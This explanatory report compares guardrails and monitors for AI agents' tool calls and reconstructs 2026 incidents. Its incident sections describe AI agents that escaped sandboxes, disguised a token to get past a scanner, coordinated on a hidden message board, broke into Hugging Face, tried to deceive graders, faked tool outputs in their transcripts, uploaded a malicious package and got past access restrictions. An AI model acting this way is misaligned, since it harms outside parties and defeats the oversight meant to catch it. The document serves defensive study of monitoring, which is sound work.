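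Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in its test, with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. It raised false alarms on 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all of them legitimate database queries with an "or" condition. Yuan and colleagues selected the 48 attacks themselves from documented techniques, in much the same categories that Aegis's patterns cover, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle other attacks. They acknowledge that Aegis may miss new variants. Nian and colleagues conclude only that checks of this kind are practical, not that one such layer makes an agent safe.

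### Written rules

A deployer can also write down which calls need attention. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, propose a small language for this. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In their example, a money transfer to anyone outside the user's family requires the user's confirmation. A rule for the shop could look like this:

```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger issue_refund
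check amount_above_order_total
enforce user_inspection
end
```

Somebody still has to program the condition `amount_above_order_total`, which must fetch the order and compare the amount with the order total. The confirmation request also has to go to an employee, because the customer would readily approve it. Instead of requiring confirmation, a rule can stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have the model re-examine its plan.

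AgentSpec, when given rules for the hazards in the tests, prevented over 90% of unsafe code executions and all hazardous actions in simulated household tasks, adding milliseconds of delay. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the household rules instead, 95.56% of the alerts were correct, but the rules caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

Rules that check only an argument's value can't distinguish a legitimate action from an attack that uses the same value. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an email address. In some of its test tasks, the user wants to write to the address, and in others, an attacker's hidden instruction tells the agent to write to it. Progent, a policy language that restricts tools and their arguments, receives the same address in both cases, so a list of permitted recipients must either let the attack through or break the legitimate tasks.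 To tell the two apart, a check needs information about where the address came from.

### Following information

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. CaMeL applies it by dividing the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program, so an email can supply a value to the plan but can't add a step to it. The other model reads untrusted text but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each value came from, and checks before each tool call whether the value may be used there.

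During the run, Fides tracks integrity labels, which show whether the system may trust a piece of data, and confidentiality labels, which show who may receive it. Fides blocks any call whose labels violate the policy.

When a model reads a labelled email and writes a new sentence, it is hard to decide whether that sentence should inherit the label. If everything the model writes inherits it, most of the run soon counts as untrusted, and the guardrail blocks legitimate calls. Labelling only copied words avoids this, but then a paraphrase removes the label.

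*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) introduces NeuroTaint, which looks for such flows in meaning as well as in wording. It works on finished traces, so it can help an auditor but can't block a call. On 85 cases where meaning connected the source to the action, it found 88.2% of the flows, while Fides found 47.1%. On 20 scenarios built with OpenAI's agent framework, Fides flagged 7 of the 10 that contained a flow and 8 of the 10 that didn't. NeuroTaint's developers ran these tests on their own benchmark, so independent tests could give different figures. A correctly detected flow isn't necessarily a violation. For example, a customer's name is supposed to pass from her email into the reply.

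### Tracing a call back to its evidence

Provenance checks ask what in the run justifies a call. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, are concerned with honest mistakes, such as an agent that sends Daniel 30 dollars when the user wanted to request 30 dollars from him. Their guardrail, ProvenanceGuard, examines only tools that change something outside the agent, and does so in three stages:

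1. **Tool.** A language model compares the tool's documentation with the step in the agent's plan. A tool for sending money doesn't fit the step "request 30 dollars".
2. **Parameter values.** The model picks out the arguments that should come from the context, such as an amount or a recipient, and looks for evidence for each. It skips arguments that the agent is supposed to compose, such as the text of an email. It also checks whether the arguments suit the step.
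3. **Interpretation.** The model receives the context without the proposed call and looks for actions that would fit. If it finds more than one, the guardrail blocks the call, because the agent would be guessing what the user wanted. She and colleagues hide the call so that the model can't simply justify it or go looking for a conflicting alternative.

The evidence condition in the second stage is

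$$\forall (p,v)\in a\;\; \exists e\in E(q,h):\ \mathrm{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e)$$

where $a$ contains the arguments to be checked, each a parameter $p$ with a value $v$, and $E(q,h)$ is the evidence in the user's request $q$ and the earlier tool calls $h$. The value need not appear word for word. An amount of 1,700 dollars follows from two months' rent at 850 dollars each.

ProvenanceGuard takes the step from the agent's plan, so a wrong call can pass the first two stages if the agent misread the request when planning. The test runs came without plans, so She and colleagues had GPT-5 reconstruct them, which may have introduced errors.

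### Grants and registered sources

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses no language model in the decision. It treats who authorised the action and where the data in it came from as separate questions.

Authority comes only from the operator's configuration or from an approval that the harness reports. A claim of approval in an email or a memory has no effect. An operator can grant the refund tool with a limit per call, a total limit, a maximum number of uses and an expiry date. AGATE stores a hash of the tool and its arguments, so a person's approval covers only that exact call. For example, an approval for 210 euros doesn't cover 260. By default, a person's approval lasts 30 minutes and allows three uses.

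A separate ledger detects repeated operations and requires approval again. In the chair refund, this would have sent the second payment attempt back to the employee. That could prevent a double payment, but it also delays legitimate retries.

To answer the second question, AGATE records the file paths, exact values and overlapping 12-character pieces of text that the agent reads, along with the source of each. When a call would send data across a protected boundary, AGATE compares the outgoing fields with these records. If it finds a match and the policy forbids sending data from that source to that destination, it denies the call.

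In one test involving a refund, a file in the agent's memory falsely claimed that the user had approved all such refunds indefinitely. With no tools declared in advance, AGATE denied the refund call for lack of authority. If the operator had broadly allowed the refund tool, the call would have passed this check, and only the data check could have stopped it.

The protection also depends on the harness. In the evaluated setup, AGATE could stop calls in DeepSeek Harness, but in OpenCode it could only record its findings.

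### Learning what is normal

Agent-Sentry learns its limits from earlier runs, so nobody has to write them. It adds fields to each tool in which the agent must state where every argument came from. These are only declared links, so Agent-Sentry also searches untrusted texts for the value. Each call then goes through up to three layers:

1. A classifier estimates the probability that the call is malicious from 17 features, such as the preceding tools and the share of arguments from untrusted sources. It allows calls below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above, and passes the rest on.
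2. A list of values from earlier legitimate runs covers arguments such as recipients and account numbers. Known values from trusted sources pass.
3. An LLM judge compares the remaining calls with the user's request. It also reads a short excerpt of any untrusted text that supplied a value, and decides whether the value came from ordinary content or from a passage that gives orders.

On Sequeira and colleagues' own benchmark, the classifier settled 96.1% of decisions and the judge only 3.1%. A judge call took 1.2 seconds, but the average delay per run was 0.073 seconds because so few decisions reached the judge. A version with hand-defined detectors in place of the learned classifier sent 31% of decisions to the judge.

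### Asking a model directly

The simplest design gives a language model the request, the history and the proposed call, and asks whether the call is acceptable. How well this works depends heavily on the model and the instructions. GPT-5, acting as a judge on the simulated office tasks in WorkBench, missed 2.3% of the faulty runs but intervened in 45.2% of the successful ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 66.8% of the faulty runs and intervened in 16.9% of the successful ones.

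Sequeira and colleagues tested their judge without the other layers. With carefully tuned instructions, it caught 95.4% of attacks and blocked 2.0% of legitimate runs. With plainer instructions, the same model caught 75.5% and blocked 18.0%. A deployer therefore has to validate the exact combination of model and prompt, and again after changing either.

### One refund in every family

Suppose the customer emails to ask for a refund of 195 euros, the order record lists 180, and the agent copies the 195 from the email into its refund request. The amount is under the shop's limit of 200. In a second version, the email and the order record both show 180, and the agent again copies the figure from the email. None of the studies tested these calls, so the verdicts below follow from the designs they describe.

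| Check | 195 from the email, order says 180 | 180 from the email, order agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier or pattern scan | Allows it, since nothing in the text looks harmful | Allows it |
| Written rule on the order total | Blocks it, because 195 is more than 180 | Allows it |
| Information-flow control | Blocks it if the policy requires a trusted amount | Blocks it on the same ground |
| ProvenanceGuard | May block it, because two amounts are possible | Allows it |
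| AGATE | Allows it under a grant of up to 200 euros, but not if an employee approved exactly 180 | Allows it in both cases, unless the data check objects |
| Agent-Sentry | Depends on where earlier runs took the amount from | Depends on the same |
| LLM judge | Blocks it if the model compares the two texts | Probably allows it |

ProvenanceGuard accepts earlier tool results, including the email, as evidence, so the second stage finds a source for 195. The third stage may then find that a refund of 180 would also fit. But if the context includes an instruction to refund the order total, the third stage might find only one suitable action, a refund of 180, and let the call pass because it doesn't have the amount the agent asked for. The second stage would then have to catch the error by deciding that 195 doesn't suit the step. The shop could catch such errors more reliably by not accepting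 customers' emails as evidence for amounts.

AGATE's text comparison helps little here. The number 180 is too short for a 12-character match, so a match would have to come from the register of exact values. Because 180 is in both the email and the order record, that match would not show which one it came from. AGATE's grants are more useful, particularly if an approval names the exact amount.

With Agent-Sentry, the outcome depends on the agent's past runs. Agent-Sentry counts a run as legitimate if nothing the agent could read contained an injected instruction, so if the agent has always copied amounts from emails, Agent-Sentry treats this as normal. If earlier runs used the order record, the email would stand out as a source. But if the call reached the judge, the judge would probably allow it, because a customer's plain statement of what she paid looks like ordinary content.

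Only information-flow control reliably acts on the source, but it also blocks the correct payment. The best solution here is still the redesigned refund tool, which fetches the order total itself.

### Safety and lost usefulness

A stricter guardrail can also block more legitimate work. *Parallax* (2026) tested one system at two settings. The default setting blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest setting blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate actions. The table lists these results with those of the other systems.

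| Test | Check | Bad cases stopped | Good cases stopped or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis, curated set | Aegis | 100% | 1.2% |
| Parallax, own set | Default setting | 98.9% | 0% |
| | Strictest setting | 100% | 36% |
| Agent-SafetyBench, unclear requests | LLM judge | 55.7% | 10.9% |
| | ProvenanceGuard | 97.9% | 14.5% |
| WorkBench | LLM judge | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| | ProvenanceGuard | 81.3% | 13.0% |
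| Agent-Sentry Bench | Progent | 97.7% | 30.8% |
| | Agent-Sentry, learned | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | CaMeL | 99.3% | 69.0% |
| | Progent | 88.4% | 6.3% |
| | Agent-Sentry, learned | 91.2% | 30.9% |
| | Agent-Sentry, hand-defined | 93.2% | 12.9% |

Results are comparable only within one test, since the attacks and tasks differ between tests. Even within a test, each team compared its own system against others. The CaMeL row comes from Sequeira and colleagues. They had to run CaMeL live because it can't check recorded runs, so its losses may include tasks that failed for other reasons. CaMeL averaged 26.6 seconds per run, compared with 4.3 for the learned version of Agent-Sentry.

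Agent-Sentry's summary reports better figures for AgentDojo and AgentDyn than the table does, with 94.3% of attacks blocked and 95.1% of legitimate runs allowed. Sequeira and colleagues got those figures by fitting the hand-defined version to the same runs they tested it on. They argue that this is fair because the policies for Progent and CaMeL also cover the whole test environment. The table's figures come from runs that Agent-Sentry had not been fitted to, which is closer to what a shop would face. When they trained the learned version only on their own benchmark and tested it on the other tasks, it blocked 35.6% of legitimate runs. They attribute this partly to new sequences of tools and partly to requests that rely on an untrusted file for details such as the account number.

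ProvenanceGuard's results are averages over 11 models. On Agent-SafetyBench, its false-alarm rate was slightly higher than the judge's. The difference was not statistically significant, but She and colleagues point out that 34 correct runs are too few to rule out a real increase. On WorkBench, some of the successful runs began with an unclear request, so stopping them wasn't always a mistake. Still, an intervention rate of 13% would interrupt 1,300 of the shop's 10,000 daily runs. At one minute each, that is almost 22 hours of staff time a day. ProvenanceGuard makes an average of 3.6 model calls per case, which took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small local one.

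Zhang, Cheng and colleagues report no overall catch rate for AGATE, so it isn't in the table. In their test of harmless file processing, AGATE denied at least one call in six of eleven scenarios. Of the eight total denials, five stopped legitimate reuse of content, two resulted from matching file names, and one correctly applied the configured policy. The agent may have finished some of these tasks anyway, so six in eleven isn't a failure rate. The researchers have not measured how much delay AGATE adds to a live run.

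Wang and colleagues list Agent-Sentry, Fides and NeuroTaint as preprints that have not been peer reviewed, while CaMeL and ProvenanceGuard have been accepted at peer-reviewed venues.

### Fixed checks or checks that follow meaning

These designs differ mainly in whether a language model takes part in the decision. A deterministic check gives the same answer every time for the same input, and an auditor can see which rule or match produced it. An employee who disputes one of AGATE's denials can look up the missing grant or the matching text.

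However, deterministic checks can no longer trace content once a model has summarised or reworded it. In one of AGATE's tests, the data check denied a call, the agent rewrote the arguments, and a later call to a simulated deletion tool went through. The false denials also come from relying on matching text, which shows only that content has moved, and a file-processing agent mostly moves content.

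Model-based checks can recognise a paraphrase, but their errors are harder to predict. Splitting the question into parts, as ProvenanceGuard does, helps to some extent. On Agent-SafetyBench, the judge's miss rate ranged from 18% to 71% depending on the model, while ProvenanceGuard's stayed below 5% with all eleven models. But on WorkBench, ProvenanceGuard's miss rate ranged from under 1% to 51%. A model that reads untrusted text can also be manipulated by it, so Sequeira and colleagues advise against using a judge as the only defence.

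Whether to use code or a model for the check depends on the argument being checked. Amounts, account numbers and recipients are short, exact values that code can compare with a trusted record, and a model adds little except uncertainty. Checking whether a reply promises the customer something the shop doesn't offer depends on what the reply means, so comparing it with a list of strings can't settle it.

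Many systems combine the two. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) builds a plan from the trusted task and the list of tools, compares each call with it in code, and uses a reasoning model only for calls that don't fit. This saves time, but a bad call that the first layer allows never reaches the model. The hand-defined version of Agent-Sentry, for instance, allows any call that triggers none of its rules. Attackers can also adapt to any kind of guardrail, so a deployer should limit what the agent can do if every check fails.

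### Matching the check to the action

Whether to hold a call for a person depends on what a mistake would cost. If $p$ is the probability that the call is wrong, $L$ the loss that the shop couldn't recover, and $c$ the cost of a review, holding the call pays off when

$$p \cdot L > c$$

Suppose a review costs 1 euro. Paying 195 euros instead of 180 loses 15 euros, so reviewing such calls is worthwhile only if more than one in 15 is wrong. For a payment of 260 euros that nobody was owed, the threshold is one in 260. A new agent's error rate is hard to estimate, so it makes sense to start with more reviews and reduce them as evidence accumulates.

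| Action | Example | Check before it runs | If the check can't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing outside the agent | Looking up an order | Access rights only | Allow and log |
| Easy to undo, small loss | Tagging a ticket | Pattern scan or simple rules | Allow and let a monitor review it |
| Hard to undo, small loss | Refund of up to 200 euros | Comparison with the order total, or a tool that fetches the amount itself | Hold for an employee |
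| Hard to undo, loss depends on the content | Email containing personal data | Source check on the recipient and the data, plus a model that reads the text | Hold for an employee |
| Hard to undo, large loss | Refund above 200 euros, deleting customer records | Narrow grant and a person's approval of the exact call | Block |

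## Monitoring deployed agents and reconstructing incidents

Guardrails check one call at a time, and some bad calls will get past them. A monitor that reads the traces afterwards can help stop later bad calls. It can also find patterns that only appear across runs, such as a customer reporting a broken lamp every week.

### From a trace to an alert

Whoever builds a monitor has to decide which traces it reads, whether a rule or a model reads them, how soon, who receives the alert and what that person may stop. The shop could run several monitors side by side:

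| Check | Traces | When | Who gets the alert | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: refund exceeds the order total | Every `issue_refund` call | Within seconds | Employee on duty | Pause the agent and block its account at the payment provider |
| Model: agent tries to get around a block | Every run with a blocked call | During the run | Employee on duty | Pause the run, then end or resume it |
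| Model: reply promises something the shop doesn't offer | Random sample of runs | Overnight | Head of support | Write to the customer and change the agent's instructions |

Having a model read a run takes time and money, so the rule is the only check the shop applies to every refund. A monitor that reads a run immediately limits the damage, while one that reads it later has the complete run and other runs to compare it with.

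The last column is easy to neglect. A fast alert helps little if the employee on duty has to wake a developer to stop the agent. An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine recommends a tested procedure for halting an agent, revoking its credentials and cancelling its queued actions. If the shop stopped its agent without cancelling the queued actions, it could still pay ten refunds that were already waiting.

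### Ten harmful calls in a million

Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, ten of them harmful. Its monitor catches 90% of harmful calls and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Every day it raises 9 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so about one alert in 557 is real. At three minutes per alert, reading them all takes about 250 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 31 people.

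If $b$ is the share of calls that are harmful, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real, called precision, is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

With $b$ at one in 100,000, the share of alerts that are real depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate, $f$. A perfect catch rate would add one true alert a day, whereas halving $f$ would remove 2,500 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, $f$ would have to fall to nine in a million. Few companies could measure a rate that low, since a test with no false alarms on 10,000 harmless calls shows only that the rate is probably below 3 in 10,000.

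It is more practical to check fewer calls, or to recheck the alerts before a person sees them. The table assumes that 50,000 of the million calls, including all ten harmful ones, change something outside the agent. The second check catches 90% of the harmful calls it receives.

| Design | True alerts | False alerts | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check on all calls | 9 | 5,000 | 1 in 557 |
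| One check on the 50,000 calls | 9 | 250 | 1 in 29 |
| All calls, then a second check that passes on 2% of false alerts | 8.1 | 100 | 1 in 13 |
| All calls, then a second check that passes on 20% of false alerts | 8.1 | 1,000 | 1 in 124 |
| The 50,000 calls, then a second check that passes on 2% | 8.1 | 5 | About 3 in 5 |

Each added stage misses some real cases, and here the overall catch rate drops from 90% to 81%. The gain also depends on whether the two checks make different mistakes. A false-alarm rate of 2% measured on ordinary calls won't hold for calls that the first check wrongly flagged, particularly if the same model runs both checks with similar instructions. The second check should therefore use information the first one lacked, such as the rest of the run or the payment provider's own records.

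Counting flags per run also reduces false alerts. If the million calls belong to 50,000 runs of 20 calls each, and the monitor alerts only when it flags at least two calls in the same run, false alerts fall to about 224 a day. This assumes that false flags occur independently, but an unusual, harmless task will often trigger several. The rule also misses harmful runs in which only one call is flagged.

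The company can't tell from production data how many harmful calls the monitor misses. In this example, the monitor misses one a day among about 995,000 calls that raise no alert, so a reviewer who reads 1,000 of them at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it. The company has to plant its own harmful calls and count how many trigger alerts.

### A staged search through 481 million transcripts

Anthropic has carried out a very large staged review. On 30 July 2026 it disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, all during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

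In a later assessment, Anthropic explains how it found the incidents. It first used an AI agent to search for transcripts in which Claude could have reached the internet, then scanned the roughly 141,000 that it believed met this criterion. The search missed a group of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while collecting material for outside investigators. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

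Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The fourth incident was missed because nobody selected its transcript for review, and later stages can't recover what an earlier one leaves out. The wider search reduces that risk but doesn't remove it, since the first stage can only find incidents that leave a recognisable trace of internet access in the transcript. Finding four known incidents again is also a small test of the catch rate. Still, a model can realistically read the 1.9%, which would be far too much for people.

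### What OpenAI and Anthropic monitor

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods, which the company first released to a limited internal group. In one run, the model was told to post its results only on Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked for them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment in which it ran, then posted its results on GitHub. In another run, after a scanner blocked an attempt that contained an access token, the model disguised the token so the scanner would not recognise it.

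A check on single calls can miss the second case because each later step can look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions as it grows for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work continues. The user knows best what the task was but also wants it finished, so alerts about actions that affect other people should probably go to someone else as well.

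To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that all the misses were of low severity, but it gives no rates. In one miss, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. A deployer would do better to grade misses by what the agent attempted, since the next such command may not time out.

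OpenAI published this account on 20 July. The same day, it found evidence linking its agents, which were running evaluations, to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI writes that its monitoring of chains of thought, the text a model writes while working towards its next action, had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research workloads. It now aims to extend this monitoring to every workload in which a model has tools.

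The report also says that OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page somebody at any hour, and that person may end the experiment. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers. Pausing whenever the teams are unsure would interrupt a lot of harmless work if most alerts were false, so these rules will only last if the false-alarm rate is low.

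Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar gap. The company monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier that checks for attempts to probe or leave a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal agent use.

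According to the same page, Anthropic uses automated monitors to flag training environments that reward cheating. By spring 2026, problems were arriving faster than staff could filter or fix them. Reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. These flags concern training rather than deployed agents, but a support team with 5,000 alerts a day would be under the same pressure.

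### Can a monitor rely on the chain of thought?

The evidence for chain-of-thought monitoring is mixed. OpenAI found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. It claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its detection of such behaviour using what it learned from the incident, so the monitor would be expected to do well on it.

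In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic ran its new chain-of-thought monitors on the incident transcripts, they caught every incident except this one. They missed it because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably.

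A monitor should therefore read the agent's actions as well as its stated reasons, and give those reasons less weight when they excuse an action. "This is only a test" is a claim by the agent, like a claim that somebody approved the refund. If the agent uploads something to a public repository, the monitor can check the repository.

Training a model to avoid a monitor's alerts can also make its written reasoning less reliable as evidence, because the model may learn to write different reasons instead of acting differently. Anthropic says that it modified its training-time classifier to avoid encouraging evasion. It also tries hard not to train on the chain of thought for this reason, but found that a fraction of its runs had done so accidentally. A company that rents a model from a developer can't check how it was trained, which is one more reason to monitor the model's actions.

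### How many firms monitor their agents

Figures on ordinary firms are scarce and come mostly from vendors. New Relic, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 2,575 people worldwide, including 278 IT and engineering professionals in financial services. Under30CEO reports that 22% of financial firms in the survey run AI agents with no monitoring, while 38% monitor their agents, compared with 44% of the wider group.

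Even if the 278 respondents were a random sample, the 22% would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The two figures for financial firms leave 40% in neither group. Some of those firms may have no agents, which would put the unmonitored share among firms with agents above 22%. "Monitoring" could mean anything from a chart of response times to a check on every payment, so the 38% is better read as an upper limit on the share that could find a wrongful refund.

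The survey also reports that financial firms detect serious outages in 35 minutes, compared with 41 for all firms. Under30CEO attributes this to better visibility. But the same survey found that financial firms monitor their agents less than others do, so the comparison doesn't support that explanation.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that ask a model to exploit a given software vulnerability. Some of the agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report gives most of the dates:

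| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents on a shared server for software packages |
| About 26 May | An internal team notices agents exchanging notes, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run that uses the server as a message board, and on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
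| 5 July | After the server fails under the agents' traffic, responders find an unauthorised administrator account and take the server offline |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume with a rebuilt server |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
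| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI says more mildly that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The dates OpenAI gives support Axios. The alert of 27 June worked, and responders correctly identified the message board two weeks before the break-in. Yet OpenAI also writes that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and importance were not apparent to the leaders in charge of incident response. They fixed the weakness that had given the agents administrator access, but the agents had a new board within two days of the restart.

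The two incident records were not linked, and more alerts of the same kind would not have helped. If the 5 July ticket had pointed to the 27 June one, the people deciding on the restart would have known that agents were cooperating across runs that were supposed to be separate.

The 19 July alert that led to the discovery came from agents' actions against OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says these actions were not part of the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. The company might have taken considerably longer to recognise its agents' role if they had not acted against its own systems.

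OpenAI already had the evidence in its records, since agents had been posting Hugging Face credentials on the message board from 10 July. OpenAI later assembled transcripts for outside investigators partly by searching for Hugging Face's web domain. A similar search on 17 July, when OpenAI was asking about its own data, might well have led to an earlier discovery, though it would also have returned many harmless matches.

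### What the logs established

OpenAI's attribution rests on matches between its records and Hugging Face's. OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation. Neither company could have edited the other's records, so the matches are much stronger evidence than either log alone.

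METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the size of the incident. Two people from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, working from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. The board's 1.2 million entries made up over 70,000 separate messages and files, because agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

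METR also estimated how much of the agents' activity on the board its transcripts covered. It drew 100 random messages from the board, searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one, and concluded that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of that activity. The shop could sample its payment provider's list in the same way.

The record was weaker on timing. The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, although a timestamp for each call would have taken only a few bytes to store. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the action times with the time and computing power available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An investigator has to rely on those estimates to work out which agent acted first.

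Some agents also falsified their transcripts. METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of them, or about 7%. In one, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, though it can't rule out having missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but METR says the alterations appear in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and neither report resolves the difference. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication.

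A second record from outside the agent's environment could have exposed the faked outputs, though a hash chain would not have. That record has to come from a machine the agent can't control, and in this incident some agents had gained full control of the machine running their sandbox.

Another weakness is that METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, because most were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. This cost roughly $400,000 in API credits. One of the reading agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved, and METR found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The number of agents that joined the attack and the descriptions of how they cooperated depend more on the model's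 reading than the message count does, since counting messages needs little interpretation.

### What was inferred: motives and beliefs

The accounts differ most on why the agents attacked. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. OpenAI's August report likewise describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. METR concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

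METR's version fits the order of events better. Within hours of the board's creation, agents had worked out how to compute the secret codes that count as solutions, though they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI had set up no such check. Agents that could already compute the codes had less reason to steal them. But this link is inferred from what agents wrote to each other and in their chains of thought, and the 700 agents may have had different motives.

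The difference affects the remedy, because keeping answers off public sites would help against agents that want answers but would do little about agents trying to find out how they will be graded. In both accounts, impossible tasks contributed. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Monitors could therefore prioritize runs that have been stuck for a long time.

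Investigators might have been able to test the motive with reruns, for instance by telling agents exactly how the scorer worked and counting how many still went to Hugging Face. METR couldn't rerun the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it and locked it away after the incident. That was sensible containment, but companies should decide in advance how investigators can safely rerun a dangerous model.

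On 30 July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. After rerunning its models, Anthropic withdrew this explanation in a later assessment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs from Claude's statements alone. Its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points within the recorded run and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

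The reruns also made another incident less reassuring than its transcript suggested. An internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising that the systems were real, but in most reruns it continued.

Even a careful investigation covers only the questions in its mandate. According to The Decoder, METR wants such investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. The six-day investigation at OpenAI did not cover where the behaviour came from, how well the safeguards worked or how the company responded, so the public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's account of those matters.

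### Why some incidents took an hour to contain and others months to find

OpenAI took nine days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face to link it to its own agents. In other 2026 cases, the delay ranged from an hour to several months.

Anthropic's detection times are the slowest on record. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar complains that an incident from April went undetected for about three months, and that Anthropic did not begin its review until two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The letter calls the April incident the earliest, but in August Anthropic identified one from January that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. The transcripts existed the whole time, but Anthropic reviewed only a sample of them and relied mostly on the test environment being closed off from the internet. An alert on any outgoing connection would have tested that assumption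 on the first day.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was much faster. According to Infosecurity Magazine, one of AISI's test agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to persuade the project's maintainer. AISI's monitoring detected unusual data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and the team contained the incident within an hour. It's unclear from the article whether the hour began with the first harmful action or with the alert. Inventing identities and writing to a maintainer takes some time, so the agent may have been active for much longer than an hour.

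AISI reported an incident with Claude Mythos 5 on 4 August, apparently this one. Anthropic notes that the model's internet access in that test was intentional. This may explain part of the difference, because a team that deliberately opens a connection has a reason to watch it. The alert required somebody to read a record of outgoing traffic, but not to judge the agent's intentions.

The Australian case is the hardest to explain. An OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines met access restrictions on a government portal, got around them and opened non-public files. Infosecurity Magazine dates the access to 18 June and says that Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health scheme, heard of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The magazine attributes the delay to slow detection of the agent's activity, but its dates can't establish this because they don't include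 the day OpenAI found out. If OpenAI found out in early September, it lacked an alert for agents that get past access restrictions. If it found out in June, the alert worked and the delay was in telling the agency.

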